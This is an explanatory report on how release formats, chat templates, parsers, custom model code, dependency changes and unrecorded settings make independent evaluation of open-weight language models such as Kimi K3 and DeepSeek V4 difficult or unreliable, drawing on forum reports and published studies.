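# How Software and Hosting Obstacles Limit Independent Testing of Released AI Models

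## What an outside evaluator needs to run a released model

An evaluator might download a newly released language model to test whether it refuses dangerous requests, such as a request for help making a nerve agent. The download is mostly very large files of numbers, which the evaluator still has to turn into a working system that can respond to questions.

A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusted. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not the developer also publishes its code and training data. An outside evaluator is a person or body that tests a model independently of its developer. Open weights matter to outside evaluators because a model behind a company's website can change or disappear without notice, and hidden instructions and filters may surround it. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific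 Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) argues that a downloaded model avoids both problems, since anyone with enough computing resources can run a known, fixed version of it on its own. The paper uses a stricter definition of "open-weight" than the everyday one, also requiring the means of converting text into the model's input, a full account of the model's design, and enough code to run it on any input. Much of the trouble with outside testing arises when a release meets only the everyday definition. The set-up cost is the work and money an evaluator needs to get the first valid test result from a model.

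### What a release contains

Most developers publish their models on Hugging Face, a website that stores each model in a repository, which is a folder with a recorded history of changes. A release may contain the following parts.

| Part | What it does |
|---|---|
| Weights | Hold the trained parameters, usually split across many files |
| Configuration | Gives the model's type and dimensions, such as the number of layers, so that software can build the structure the weights fill |
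| Tokenizer | Converts text into tokens, the numbered fragments of words that the model processes, and converts its output back into text |
| Chat template | Turns a conversation into the exact token sequence that the model learned to read in training |
| Model code | Defines the model's calculations; where standard libraries lack them, the developer ships custom model code with the weights |
| Reference engine | Runs the model in the developer's own way, often as a demonstration |
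| Recommended settings | Supply default values for generating text, such as how much chance enters the choice of words |
| Licence | Sets out who may run, change and host the model, and on what terms |

The parts differ enormously in size. A copy of Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released in July 2026, takes up 1.56 terabytes on Hugging Face, nearly all of it in 96 weight files. The program that builds its prompts takes up 23 kilobytes and the file of recommended settings 53 bytes, yet a mistake in either can spoil a test as thoroughly as a damaged weight file. Developers also leave parts out or replace them. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, ships its V4 models without a chat template in the usual format and supplies Python scripts instead, along with code for running the model locally. In *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, Simon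 Willison (2025), a programmer who tests many models, describes typical releases as "an opaque set of model weights plus loose instructions" for a single platform, if users are lucky.

The evaluator has to get other software elsewhere, including an inference engine, the program that loads the weights and generates output. Widely used engines include vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp. Each engine has dependencies, which are other software it needs to run, often in a particular version. Some engines also need the weights in their own format. For example, llama.cpp, known for running models on ordinary computers, reads a format called GGUF, so somebody must first write and run a conversion script for each new kind of model. Lee, Li and Widder (2026), in *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center*, conclude that weights are useful only through such formats, scripts and engines, which the model's developer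 often does not maintain.

### From the weights to a score

Testing a downloaded model takes five steps: loading the weights, building the prompt, generating a response, parsing it and scoring it. Any step can have a blocking failure, which stops the test, or a silent failure, which lets the test finish but changes its result. *HEPTOOLBENCH 1.2* (Singh and Vempati, 2026) gives an example of each from particle physics simulation software: an invalid particle name halts the program, whereas entering the total collision energy as the energy of each beam produces a valid run at the wrong energy. Blocking failures take time to fix and exclude evaluators who cannot fix them. Silent failures are arguably worse for everyone else, because the evaluator may publish the incorrect result.

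To load a model, the engine reads the configuration, builds the model's structure in memory and copies the weights into it. In Transformers, the standard Python library for this work, one command does all of this. Hugging Face's *Loading models* explains that the command uses weights in the safetensors format when it can, because the older pickle format is insecure (a pickle file can run code on the machine that opens it). Loading fails if the engine does not support the model's design, if a dependency has the wrong version, or if the weights do not fit into the memory of the available GPUs, the processors that do most of the calculation. One user who set up Kimi K3 on sixteen data-centre GPUs reported on Moonshot AI's page that the weights took up so much memory in vLLM that there was no room for conversations of useful length. SGLang ran the same files after two fixes.

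An evaluator can load a model successfully and still test the wrong version. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* gives "main", the current state of a repository, as the default version, so two evaluators who download a model a month apart may test different files under the same name. The copy may also be quantized, meaning that its weights are stored in fewer bits to save memory, which sometimes reduces accuracy. Results from a heavily quantized copy may not apply to the original model.

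**Building the prompt.** A chat model continues a sequence of tokens, so the evaluator has to format the conversation as it was in training, with control tokens marking where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* shows that two models built on the same base can use different markers, and warns that the wrong ones make performance drastically worse. If the prompt lacks the marker that opens the model's reply, the model may continue the user's message. In a test of refusals, it would then add to the dangerous request instead of responding to it.

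A missing chat template is at least easy to notice. According to vLLM's *OpenAI-Compatible Server*, every chat request fails if the model has no template and the user supplies none. When a proposed change to Kimi K3's tokenizer removed its Python prompt builder, a reviewer on Hugging Face immediately got an error message that no chat template was set.

Other faults at this step give no such warning. According to a discussion on Moonshot AI's page, a user who wrote a template for Kimi K3 found that the official prompt builder skips any message whose sender has an unrecognized label. One such label is "developer", now the preferred label in OpenAI's interface for the standing instructions that govern a conversation. An evaluator who used this label to tell the model to refuse certain requests would be testing the model without that instruction. The same user also checked a substitute template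 that volunteers had posted within hours of the release, and found that it differed from the official format in every conversation that offered the model tools.

Using the wrong command to convert text into tokens can also cause a crash. A report on Moonshot AI's page describes two commands in Kimi K3's tokenizer that encode the same piece of text differently. One produces ordinary tokens, but the other produces token number 163,840, which causes a crash when looked up because the model's declared vocabulary ends at 163,839. The fault affects only people who bypass the official prompt builder.

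**Generating.** At each step, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The engine turns the scores into probabilities, picks a token, appends it and repeats. Temperature (*T*) divides the scores before the conversion, so a token *i* with score *z*<sub>i</sub> has a probability proportional to exp(*z*<sub>i</sub>/*T*). A low *T* makes the most likely tokens even more likely, and *T* = 1 leaves the model's own distribution unchanged. Top-p sampling then keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*.

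An evaluator who sets neither temperature nor top-p still gets a value for each. vLLM takes its defaults from the model developer's settings file if there is one, unless the user switches this off. *Where can I locate the default parameter values for a specific model?* describes the same practice at Together AI, which hosts models, with a default temperature of 0.6 and top-p of 0.9 for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. DeepSeek recommends 1.0 for both in its V4 models. A test that doesn't set temperature may therefore run at different temperatures on different models.

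Many recent models also write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and the user can choose how much reasoning they do. Willison recounts how Microsoft's Azure service ran an old version of vLLM that ignored this choice and ran every request at medium effort. Users received fluent answers and no error. At this step, an evaluation can also fail outright because the engine runs out of memory partway through a long response or the request times out.

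A parser separates a model's raw output into reasoning, answer and, in tests of agents, tool calls, which are structured requests to run a program or search the web. vLLM's *Kimi-K3* (2026), a set of instructions for running that model, specifies one parser for reasoning and another for tool calls. A server without the right parser may reject every request that involves tools. The instructions also warn that the model occasionally writes a tool call in a form its parser was not designed for. If the parser then treats the call as ordinary text, the tool never runs, and the model appears in the record to have chosen not to act.

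Longer conversations add another source of error, because each parsed response has to go back into the next prompt. Kimi K3's instructions on Hugging Face require the user to return the model's earlier reasoning along with its answers. Test software that keeps only the answers will run without an error message, but the conversations will differ from those used in training.

**Scoring.** An evaluation harness, such as Inspect from the UK government's AI Security Institute, feeds test items to the model and scores its answers using a fixed rule, an answer key or a second model as judge. If the harness cannot reach the judge or expects a field that the engine does not supply, the run stops. Small differences between scoring rules produce no error and show up only in the score. Some of the scorers that Singh and Vempati built reject an answer that has formatting marks around it or visible reasoning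 before it, while others remove these and score the answer that remains.

In safety tests, these errors can raise or lower the score. A broken set-up can make a model look safe because garbled text contains no usable recipe for a nerve agent. If the set-up drops an instruction to refuse, the model can look more dangerous than it is in ordinary use.

### Two routes to a running model

Self-hosting means running the model on hardware that the evaluator owns or rents. The evaluator then controls every step above and can have white-box access, which means being able to read or change the weights and the model's internal activations (the intermediate values it computes) as well as see its outputs. A laptop can run small models, but an evaluator may be unable to run the largest ones even when their weights are public. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported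 that the company put the weights of its newer flagship online in November 2026 for anyone to deploy independently. The model's 2.8 trillion parameters occupy 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits (two bytes) each, and 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits each. 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, concludes that being able to download such a model is far from being able to run it, and that a single machine with consumer graphics cards has practically no chance. For the earlier Kimi K3, which is the same size, vLLM specifies at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 data-centre GPUs and rates the difficulty as "hard". The evaluator also has to trust the developer's programs, since the loading instructions on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page turn on a setting that lets custom model code run.

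An evaluator can instead use a hosting provider, a company that runs an open-weight model and sells access to it through an API (an interface that lets one program send requests to another). This removes the hardware problem and most of the installation work. However, the evaluator usually has only black-box access, meaning they can see the model's outputs but not its internals, and the provider chooses the engine, quantization and default settings, which may differ from a competitor's. Some evaluators use a router, a service that passes each request to one of several hosting providers, so two questions from the same test may run on different set-ups.

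There may also be no provider that hosts the model. Companies host the models that customers will pay for, and a licence can further limit which companies offer them. Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K3 lets anyone use, copy and modify the model free of charge. But a business that sells access to models, and whose group takes in more than $20 million over twelve months, must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use. An evaluator who runs the model privately doesn't need this agreement, but one who relies on a large provider needs that provider to have it.

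### Who the outside evaluators are

Government institutes are probably the best placed to self-host. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation employ engineers as well as researchers and can use public money for computing. Nonprofits such as METR and EleutherAI may have comparable skill, but they have fewer people and their budgets depend largely on donors. Companies evaluate models for commercial reasons. Artificial Analysis, for example, compares models and hosting providers for prospective customers. Such a firm can buy API access to dozens of models without owning a GPU.

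Academics often share a university cluster, wait their turn to use it and leave the engineering to students. They also combine local and hosted models. Singh and Vempati, at the Indian Institute of Science, ran small open-weight models locally and used large ones through hosted services. They note that physicists have their own reasons to prefer local models, including unpublished data that must stay inside an institution and computing nodes with restricted access to outside networks.

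Volunteers are the most varied group. Willison runs models on a Mac laptop. He chooses an engine and a level of quantization each time, and finds it hard to tell how much the quantization matters. The user who got Kimi K3 working had sixteen data-centre GPUs. According to the report on Moonshot AI's page, the person who found the stray token numbers in the model's tokenizer did so without downloading the weights.

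## Model code that standard libraries do not include

Running a model requires code for its calculations as well as its weights and configuration. The Transformers library contains this code for established designs, so a new model needs its own code only if its design is new.

For example, Moonshot AI lists 93 layers for Kimi K3, of which 69 use a new mechanism called Kimi Delta Attention and 24 use another called Gated MLA. A configuration file can hold those numbers, but the software that reads it must already have code for how Kimi Delta Attention combines a token with the tokens before it. Without the developer's code, every user would have to rebuild the design by hand, according to *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026).

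The code must also get right some details that can't be read from the weights. Many models encode a token's position by grouping a list of numbers into pairs and rotating each pair through an angle proportional to the position. One convention pairs each number with its neighbour, and another pairs it with the number half a list away. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp uses the neighbour convention in its main attention mechanism and the half-list convention in its indexer, which selects the earlier tokens to attend to. In November 2025, DeepSeek announced that its own demonstration code had used the wrong convention in the indexer, which could have made the model perform worse. The mistake would not have caused a crash, because both conventions accept the same numbers and return a list of the same length.

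### What trust_remote_code switches on

Hugging Face's *Sharing custom models* shows developers how to publish a model together with the code it relies on, so that people can use it before Transformers includes it. To load such a model, the user sets an option called trust_remote_code to True. Loading then goes as follows:

1. Transformers downloads the configuration, which names the Python files and classes that the model needs.
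2. If the library has no code of its own for the model, it checks the option. Without permission, it stops.
3. With permission, it downloads the Python files to the user's machine.
4. Python imports the files. Importing a file runs it, so any instruction outside a function takes effect immediately.
5. The library builds the model from the newly imported classes and copies in the weights.

Siddiq and colleagues illustrate this with DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek released in January 2025. The user's ten-line program names the R1 repository, sets the option to True and sends the model the prompt "Who are you?" When the program runs, the library downloads and executes configuration_deepseek.py, which imports two parts of Transformers, sets up a log and defines a class for the model's settings.

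That file is harmless, but Python would also run a file that copied the user's passwords. The code runs with the same privileges as any other program the user starts, so it can read the user's files, use saved credentials and open network connections. On a university cluster, it can access anything the researcher's account can. The safetensors format does not prevent this, because it only keeps programs out of the weight files.

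The code can also change after an evaluator has read it, either because the developer updates it or because an attacker takes over the developer's account. Hugging Face therefore advises users to load a specific revision by its commit hash, an identifier for one exact state of the repository. Siddiq and colleagues found that some developers confused loading a specific revision with the trust option, and others thought the option only let the library read a model's metadata.

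### How many models need custom code

The same study is the first large count of custom code across model hubs, covering Hugging Face, OpenCSG, ModelScope, OpenMMLab and PyTorch Hub. On Hugging Face, 36,697 of 2,107,935 repositories (1.74%) had custom code. The share was 3.20% on OpenCSG and 4.65% on ModelScope. It was 100% on OpenMMLab and PyTorch Hub, but those two hubs together have only 42 repositories. The researchers included all of OpenMMLab's automatically because that hub uses its own loading library. Text generation accounted for 64.4% of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code.

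The 1.74% figure is a poor measure of how often custom code obstructs evaluators, because most of the two million repositories are of no interest to someone choosing a new model to test. They include huge numbers of fine-tuned, compressed and copied versions of older models. If developers released fifty important new models in a year and all fifty needed custom code, they would make up about 0.002% of the repositories on Hugging Face. The study's figure would be almost the same if none of them did. To measure how often evaluators face this problem, researchers would have to list important releases and check each one in its first weeks.

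The count could also be too high or too low. The researchers included a repository if it had Hugging Face's "custom_code" tag, a file called tokenizer.py, \_\_init\_\_.py or hubconf.py, or a Python file whose name began with "modeling\_", "tokenization\_" or "configuration\_". Many ordinary Python projects contain an \_\_init\_\_.py file that has nothing to do with loading a model. A repository may also keep its old modelling files after Transformers has added the model's design. The researchers traced the 128,487 Python files they had collected and found that only 67,009 could run during loading.

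Copies are also counted separately. A repository with a change titled *Duplicate from moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905* contains the same configuration_deepseek.py file as the original, so the same code is counted twice. Such copies may add substantially to the total. The number of new Hugging Face repositories with custom code peaked at 4,898 in April 2025, when Meta released Llama 4 and Alibaba released Qwen3, and the study attributes the peak to the thousands of variants that followed.

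The researchers' rule would probably miss DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which came out after the study. Its repository has one folder of programs for building prompts and another for running the model, and an evaluator has to use the prompt program or a faithful copy of it. But V4-Pro's page doesn't have the "custom_code" tag, which the page for DeepSeek's V3.1-Base has, and the prompt program's name begins with "encoding\_", which isn't on the researchers' list.

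The study also ran security scanners over the code. One scanner, Bandit, found at least one "security smell", a pattern that may indicate a weakness, in 7.70% of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code. Two others, Semgrep and CodeQL, flagged 4.60% and 5.16%. These figures overstate the risk. About 78% of Bandit's findings on Hugging Face were assert statements, which programmers commonly use to check their assumptions and which are usually harmless. Over 98% of CodeQL's findings were a single kind of warning about how programs compare secret values. The results also depend heavily on the scanner. On OpenCSG, Bandit flagged 31.92% of repositories and CodeQL flagged 0.50%. A search for known malware signatures mostly matched file formats and found no clear evidence of embedded malware.

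A clean scan is weak reassurance, though, because scanners look for known patterns and Python programs can assemble their instructions as they run. In one of its more serious findings, Bandit flagged as unsafe 3,803 places where the code downloaded further files from Hugging Face. An evaluator who keeps to one version of the main repository could therefore still end up running other files that change.

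### Run it, isolate it, rewrite it or wait

Siddiq and colleagues also read 612 discussions, bug reports and proposed code changes about the trust option. They didn't sort the writers by employer or pick out safety evaluators, so applying their findings to the choices that different institutions face requires some inference.

Running the code as it comes takes the least work, and is probably the usual choice for volunteers and students with their own machines. A good programmer can make it safer by reading the files first and then loading exactly that version. But some evaluators don't have this choice. Developers in the discussions reported that managed services such as Amazon's SageMaker restricted remote code, and that some leaderboards banned it. A leaderboard with such a ban can't rank a model with a new design until a standard library supports it.

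Evaluators also cannot count on the hubs to protect them, because none of the five hubs fully isolates custom code while it loads. In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) found that most hubs and software frameworks deal with the risks only partly, often by leaving them to the user. They also found six previously unknown vulnerabilities in features that the makers had advertised as secure, and their survey suggests that users trust such features because of how the makers describe them. The risks are especially awkward for safety evaluators, who may be testing a model because its developer hasn't earned much trust.

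Isolation means running the code on a machine or in a restricted environment that holds no credentials and, after the download, has no network connection. This takes an engineer and GPUs that can be set aside for it. Government institutes and large companies presumably have both. An academic on a shared cluster can isolate the code only if the cluster's administrators allow it.

Evaluators can easily fail to isolate model code, even when they copy a recommended command. The command that vLLM recommends for running Kimi K3 across two machines uses a Docker container, which normally limits a program's access to the rest of the computer, but it includes the "privileged" option, which removes most of those limits. It also gives the container access to the folder where Hugging Face's tools store downloaded models and, by default, the user's access token.

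Rewriting a model's code for a standard library removes the need to trust the developer's version, but it requires people who understand both the model's design and the library. Hugging Face's *Legacy model contribution* says contributors will learn about the model's architecture, the library's design principles and how to test large models efficiently. Checking the rewritten code usually means running the original for comparison. Mistakes can be as subtle as DeepSeek's. The release notes for vLLM's version for Apple computers say it recognizes parts of Hunyuan, a Tencent model family, but still has a mismatch in the order of two operations, and don't claim complete support.

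Model developers do little of this work themselves, at least for llama.cpp. Lee and colleagues examined 69 model families that had each received at least five accepted code contributions. The median family received none from its own developer, and developers accounted for 6.7% of the activity overall. llama.cpp's core team did 34.4%, and people with no known affiliation did 30.2%. An outside evaluator who rewrites a model therefore joins a small group of maintainers and volunteers. Few nonprofits or university groups can spare an engineer for that whenever a new design appears.

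AI coding agents have made such code much easier to write, but somebody still has to check it. Hugging Face's *Contribute to Transformers* reports that agent-written contributions are overwhelming the library's maintainers and that review is the bottleneck. It asks first-time contributors not to use coding agents to submit changes for now. An evaluator could still use an agent to write a private version, but would risk publishing results from code that nobody else has examined.

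Waiting for official support takes no engineering time, and many developers in the discussions asked maintainers to build particular models into the library so that nobody would need the trust option. A month's delay hardly matters to an academic whose paper takes a year, but it is a serious problem for a government institute that wants to find a dangerous capability before thousands of people have downloaded the model.

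### Prompt formats and parsers

A model can run on standard modelling code and still need custom code to build its prompts and interpret its output. The gpt-oss models, which OpenAI released in August 2025, were trained to use a format called Harmony that structures conversations, reasoning and tool calls. OpenAI warns that the models "will not work correctly" without it, but says that hosting providers and engines such as vLLM handle the formatting for their users. Anyone who builds their own software for running the model, as a researcher with an unusual experiment might, has to handle it themselves. Everyone else relies on the engine or provider to have followed the format correctly.

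Most developers write chat templates in Jinja, a small language for filling in text. DeepSeek released its V3.2 model in December 2025 without a Jinja template, as NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V3.2* notes. The release changed the format for tool calls and let the model reason while using tools, and DeepSeek supplied Python scripts and test cases for the new format. It did the same with V4 in April 2026.

A developer might give up on Jinja for a technical reason. OpenAI's widely copied interface delivers the details of a tool call as text in the JSON data format. Kimi K3's prompt builder takes this text apart and gives each detail its own markers. A volunteer who translated the prompt builder into Jinja explained in a discussion on Moonshot AI's page that no template can reproduce this step, because Transformers gives templates no way to read JSON. Kimi K3's predecessor, K2, did come with a Jinja template.

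The makers of other software then have to recreate the format. vLLM has a special wrapper for DeepSeek-V3.2's prompts. One user wrote in *Humble request for a stable vLLM/SGLang deployment setup for DeepSeek-V3.2* that they had asked an AI to convert DeepSeek's script into a Jinja template. Unsloth, a company that prepares models for ordinary computers, was more careful. It reports in *DeepSeek-V4-Flash-GGUF* that it compared its own template with the official format on over 4,000 conversations.

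Parsers cause a similar problem. SGLang's *DeepSeek-V3.2*, the engine's instructions for this family of models, specifies one tool-call parser for V3.2-Exp and a different one for V3.2, while V3.2-Speciale doesn't support tools. An evaluator who reuses a command written for a model with almost the same name could easily specify the wrong parser.

A recreated format can differ from the original in many ways, as one for Kimi K3 did. Unsloth made the early substitute template that differed from the official format whenever a conversation included tools. In a discussion on Unsloth's page, the volunteer reported that it also differed in 405 of 824 conversations without tools. Some differences were small, such as the order of items in a list, but one changed the meaning of the conversation. Suppose the model calls one tool for the weather in Zurich and another for the time, and the time arrives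 first. Moonshot AI's program puts the results back in the right order. The template kept the order of arrival but labelled the results in the order of the requests, so the model would receive "14:00" as the weather. Results often arrive out of order when tools run at the same time, so this error could occur repeatedly in a test of an AI agent.

The volunteer's template matched the official program on 24,000 random conversations. Another user found that it failed in llama.cpp when a tool result followed a tool call, because a variable called "items" clashed with a function built into that engine's template software. Renaming the variable fixed the problem. A template that works in one engine evidently needs to be tested again before it is used in another.

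These faults can greatly change a test result. In July 2025, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2* (2025) recorded a fix for a template bug that broke tool use in longer conversations. In a discussion titled *Update tokenizer_config.json*, a user who proposed a correction to K2's template reported that it raised the model's score on a simulated airline customer-service test from 14% to 50%. The old template omitted all previous tool calls, so the model couldn't see what it had already done. This is one user's result on one test, but the explanation is convincing. A similar fault in a test of dangerous capabilities could make a model look much less able to carry out a long task than it is.

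Transformers can apply Kimi K3's official prompt format only with trust_remote_code switched on, which is a further difficulty for evaluators who refuse to run a developer's code. The prompt program uses only Python's standard library and runs without the weights or a GPU, so a cautious evaluator can read it, run it separately and check any template against it. This is much less work than rewriting the model.

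### Which models get support on the first day

Most evaluators never have to write modelling code for a major release, because the makers of inference engines write it for them. vLLM supported DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp on the day of its release, and did the same in November 2026 for Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines. vLLM's instructions for Kimi K3 were written before the weights were public. They label the model "pre-release" and give only an estimate of its memory needs until the weights are published. Moonshot AI had presumably shared the design with vLLM in advance.

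However, using a model on its release day often requires an experimental version of the software. Kimi K3 initially needed a special Docker image or a nightly build, an automatic daily version that hasn't gone through the usual release process. The first regular version with full support was vLLM 0.27.0, released in August 2026. Meanwhile, the general instructions on Kimi K3's Hugging Face page were to install the regular version of vLLM, and they left out the trust option and the parsers.

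Support for DeepSeek V4 took longer to stabilize. DeepSeek released V4-Pro on April 23, 2026. Within a week, a user reported on vLLM's forum that the latest version of the engine, 0.20, was incompatible with running V4 locally. The release notes for version 0.22.0, from the end of May, describe a "major hardening pass" for the model, which reorganized its code and added several features (vLLM, 2026). An evaluator who tested V4 in its first week therefore used substantially different software from one who tested it in June. The engine can affect scores, but many evaluators don't record its version.

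Testers may have to trust the developer's code even when an inference engine supports the model. vLLM has its own code for Kimi K3's calculations, but its recommended command still turns on trust_remote_code, probably because the tokenizer is a Python program from Moonshot AI.

The models that vLLM supports early seem to come mostly from large or well-known developers. vLLM 0.27.0 added models from Alibaba, Google and LG as well as Kimi K3, and version 0.29.0 added others from Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia. Smaller developers have another option because vLLM can run some models using their code in Transformers, but only once a model has code that is compatible with that library. In 2025, vLLM 0.10.1 added support this way for SmolLM3, a small model from Hugging Face, and Emu3, which works with images as well as text.

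In spring 2026, users on vLLM's forum were still asking about support for MiniMax-M2.5 and MiniCPM-o 4.5, both from Chinese developers less prominent than DeepSeek or Alibaba. Because release notes mostly list successes and forum posts mostly report problems, neither source shows for what share of new designs support is delayed, or for how long.

Moonshot AI recommends the engines vLLM, SGLang and TokenSpeed for Kimi K3. It doesn't recommend llama.cpp, the engine that people without data-centre hardware are most likely to use. Volunteers who tested their Kimi K3 templates in llama.cpp relied partly on one contributor's separate copy of the engine's code.

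## Dependencies and settings that go unrecorded

A model that ran in its first month can stop running a year later, even if nobody has changed its files, because the other software it needs keeps changing. Python's package installer usually fetches the newest compatible version of a package unless a version is specified. Developers can prevent this by pinning the dependency, which means naming an exact version, such as Transformers 4.57.0. If they name a package but no version, two evaluators who install it six months apart may get different versions. If they leave a package off the list of dependencies, evaluators find out it is missing from an error message and have to guess the version.

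Loading a fixed revision of the model's repository keeps the model's own code the same but does not stop the libraries it depends on from changing.

### How an update broke DeepSeek-MoE-16B

DeepSeek published DeepSeek-MoE-16B in early 2024 with custom model code. Line 50 of the modelling file imports a function, is_torch_fx_available, from Transformers. The function checked whether the user's copy of PyTorch, the library that does the numerical work, had a feature called torch.fx. By version 5.0.0, Transformers supported only PyTorch versions with this feature, so its maintainers deleted the function.

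A user with Transformers 5.0.0, PyTorch 2.10.0 and Python 3.12 then tried to load the model. According to janbernloehr, in *Removal of is_torch_fx_available in v5.0 breaks trust_remote_code models*, Python stopped at line 50 because it could not import the removed function. The weights were intact, and the function would always have returned "True". janbernloehr suggests restoring it as a function that simply returns that value.

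That would have fixed only one of three faults. A correction proposed on the model's page, Hugging Face's *Fix compatibility with transformers 5.0*, lists two more. Transformers had renamed the setting for how the model encodes token positions, and could fill it in even where the model's configuration left it empty. Transformers also passed the model extra arguments that the old code didn't accept. An evaluator repairing the model by hand could fix one error and then run into another.

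The correction also makes the code use the ordinary encoding when it doesn't recognize a method of scaling positions, whereas the original code stops. This is harmless for a model that uses no scaling. But if somebody copied the correction into a model that needs scaling, the program could run with the wrong positions without reporting an error.

The easiest solution is to install an older version of Transformers. But if the inference engine or evaluation harness needs version 5, the evaluator must keep two separate installations or repair the model's code.

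Hugging Face's *Remove torch.fx guard for pytorch &lt; 1.13* records that another model stopped working with Transformers 4.48.0, a minor update, because its code imported a different check for old versions of PyTorch. DeepSeek-V3's code called a method that a later release removed. In *Fix generation with latest transformers*, kylesayrs proposed a replacement so that the model could generate text again.

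vLLM's *Upgrade to Transformers v5* (2026), a list its maintainers have kept since March 2026, names 17 model designs that the engine's tests run only with older versions of Transformers. Eleven can't go beyond version 4.57. The other six work with early releases of version 5 but not later ones, so even a minor update broke them. Most of the 17 process images or sound, and the list covers only models that vLLM tests. The maintainers recommend adding a broken model to Transformers rather than waiting for its developer to fix the custom code, because some developers never do. Transformers is also updating more often. The release notes in *pypi transformers 5.0.0* announce minor releases every week instead of every five weeks.

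An update can also change a result without stopping the test. vLLM's list includes a "numerical regression" in a model that converts text into vectors. With Transformers 5.14, dots.ocr, a model that reads text from images of documents, crashes on only some inputs, according to Hugging Face's *Guard cache_position against None in prepare_inputs_for_generation*. If an evaluation harness skips those inputs, the score covers only the documents that the model could process, which may be easier or harder than the rest.

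### What published papers record

An evaluator who wants to repeat an old test needs to know which software it used. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) examines how often researchers report this. The three researchers searched more than 35,000 papers accepted by five leading conferences on machine learning and language processing from 2023 to 2025, and identified 9,018 whose authors had run open-weight language models themselves.

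Reading so many papers by hand would have taken too long, so the researchers used a language model to classify them. They first removed clearly irrelevant papers with a keyword search. They then ran the text of each remaining paper through Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, which generated a short explanation and a decision on whether to include the paper in the survey. For included papers, they also used the model to find the name of an inference engine and a link to the paper's code. An ordinary program then searched the linked GitHub repositories for files that usually list dependencies, such as requirements.txt.

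The researchers sorted papers into four reproducibility tiers. The table combines their counts. Papers whose repositories held no code are in Tier 0 or Tier 1, depending on whether the text named an engine.

| Tier | What the authors provide | Papers | Share of 9,018 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 0 | No usable code and no named engine | 1,717 | 19% |
| 1 | A named engine but no usable code | 1,000 | 11% |
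| 2 | Code without a file specifying its software environment | 1,778 | 20% |
| 3 | Code with such a file | 3,860 | 43% |
| Not assessed | A link to code or a project page outside GitHub | 663 | 7% |

Of the 9,018 papers, 2,257 offered no code, and 820 of these named the engine. Another 6,098 linked directly to a GitHub repository. The program found an environment file in 3,860 of those repositories and none in 1,778. The remaining 460 had been deleted, were empty or held only documentation. The repositories with no environment file therefore make up 29% of the 6,098, or 37% if the 460 without code are included. Pape and colleagues also give the number as 1,778, but write that "over a third" of released repositories lack a defined environment.

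To check the classifier, the researchers read 50 randomly chosen papers for each of its three tasks. They agreed with it on 88% of decisions about relevance, 96% about code links and 94% about engines. With only 50 papers per task, the true rate of agreement on relevance could plausibly be anywhere from about 76% to 94%. On relevance, the classifier mostly erred by missing papers that used little-known models or mentioned using a model only in an appendix. It was also instructed to reject doubtful cases. The true number of relevant papers is therefore probably higher than 9,018, but the check doesn't show whether the missed papers document their software better or worse than the others.

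The tiers are also only a rough measure of whether anyone could repeat the work. The researchers acknowledge that a paper can reach Tier 3 with a package list that gives no versions. Their program also accepted a Makefile or a package.json file, either of which may contain nothing about the inference engine. But a Tier 2 paper may name its engine in the text or list versions in its instructions. The classifier could also accept papers whose authors used open-weight models through a hosting provider and may not have known which engine it ran.

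Even a complete list of packages leaves out much of what an evaluator needs, usually including the temperature, the chat template and the revision of the weights. The share of papers that anyone could repeat exactly is therefore probably well below 43%.

### Missing files, wrong defaults and absent documentation

Researchers were documenting similar problems before most of today's open-weight models existed. For *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023), Jiang, Synovic and colleagues interviewed 12 Hugging Face users and collected the histories of 63,182 model packages. The users' main difficulties included missing information about models and differences between claimed and actual performance. For *Deep Learning Model Reuse in the HuggingFace Community* (2024), Taraghi, Dorcelus and colleagues drew a random sample from 11,175 forum topics and sorted the problems into 17 categories.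 The largest category, using and understanding models, had 106 instances (14%), while tutorials and documentation had 60 (8%) and inference and deployment had 28 (4%). The researchers traced the causes of 72 solved problems and attributed 42 to gaps in the user's knowledge.

These studies cover a period when the most discussed model on the forum was BERT, a small model used mainly to classify text. Many of the users were also training models, which an evaluator usually doesn't need to do.

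In *From Release to Adoption*, Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) read 8,373 issue reports from 31 software projects that build on published models. They found 840 about reusing a model, including 37 about missing model files. Projects took significantly longer to resolve these 840 than other reports. The researchers chose the projects from a dataset collected in July 2023, so the study is weak evidence about recent releases. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) is more relevant because it covers 705 failures that users reported while fine-tuning or deploying open-source language models. It concludes that users struggle mainly with deployment and configuration, and less with flaws in the models. Both studies rely on reported problems, so they can't show how often a model works without trouble.

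A missing configuration file stops a model from loading, but other missing information is easier to overlook. In *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) examined 317,133 language models and found that more than half of the entries for licence and for reuse method were empty. The reuse method is how one model was made from another, for example by quantization. Without this information, an evaluator might mistake an altered copy for the original.

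Ajibode and colleagues also found that derived models often lose general settings, such as temperature, from their configuration files. Some developers may have moved these settings to a separate file. If the settings are missing altogether, the derived model runs on the engine's defaults and may behave differently from the original.

A wrong default can greatly lower a model's score. *Broken on Arrival* (Patodiya, 2026) tested models from Ollama, a popular program for running models on personal computers, on 164 programming tasks. Two versions of DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B that a volunteer had uploaded to Hugging Face came without a chat template, so Ollama used a generic one, and they solved only 16 and 18 tasks. The same files solved 98 and 101 with the format that the model's developer documents.

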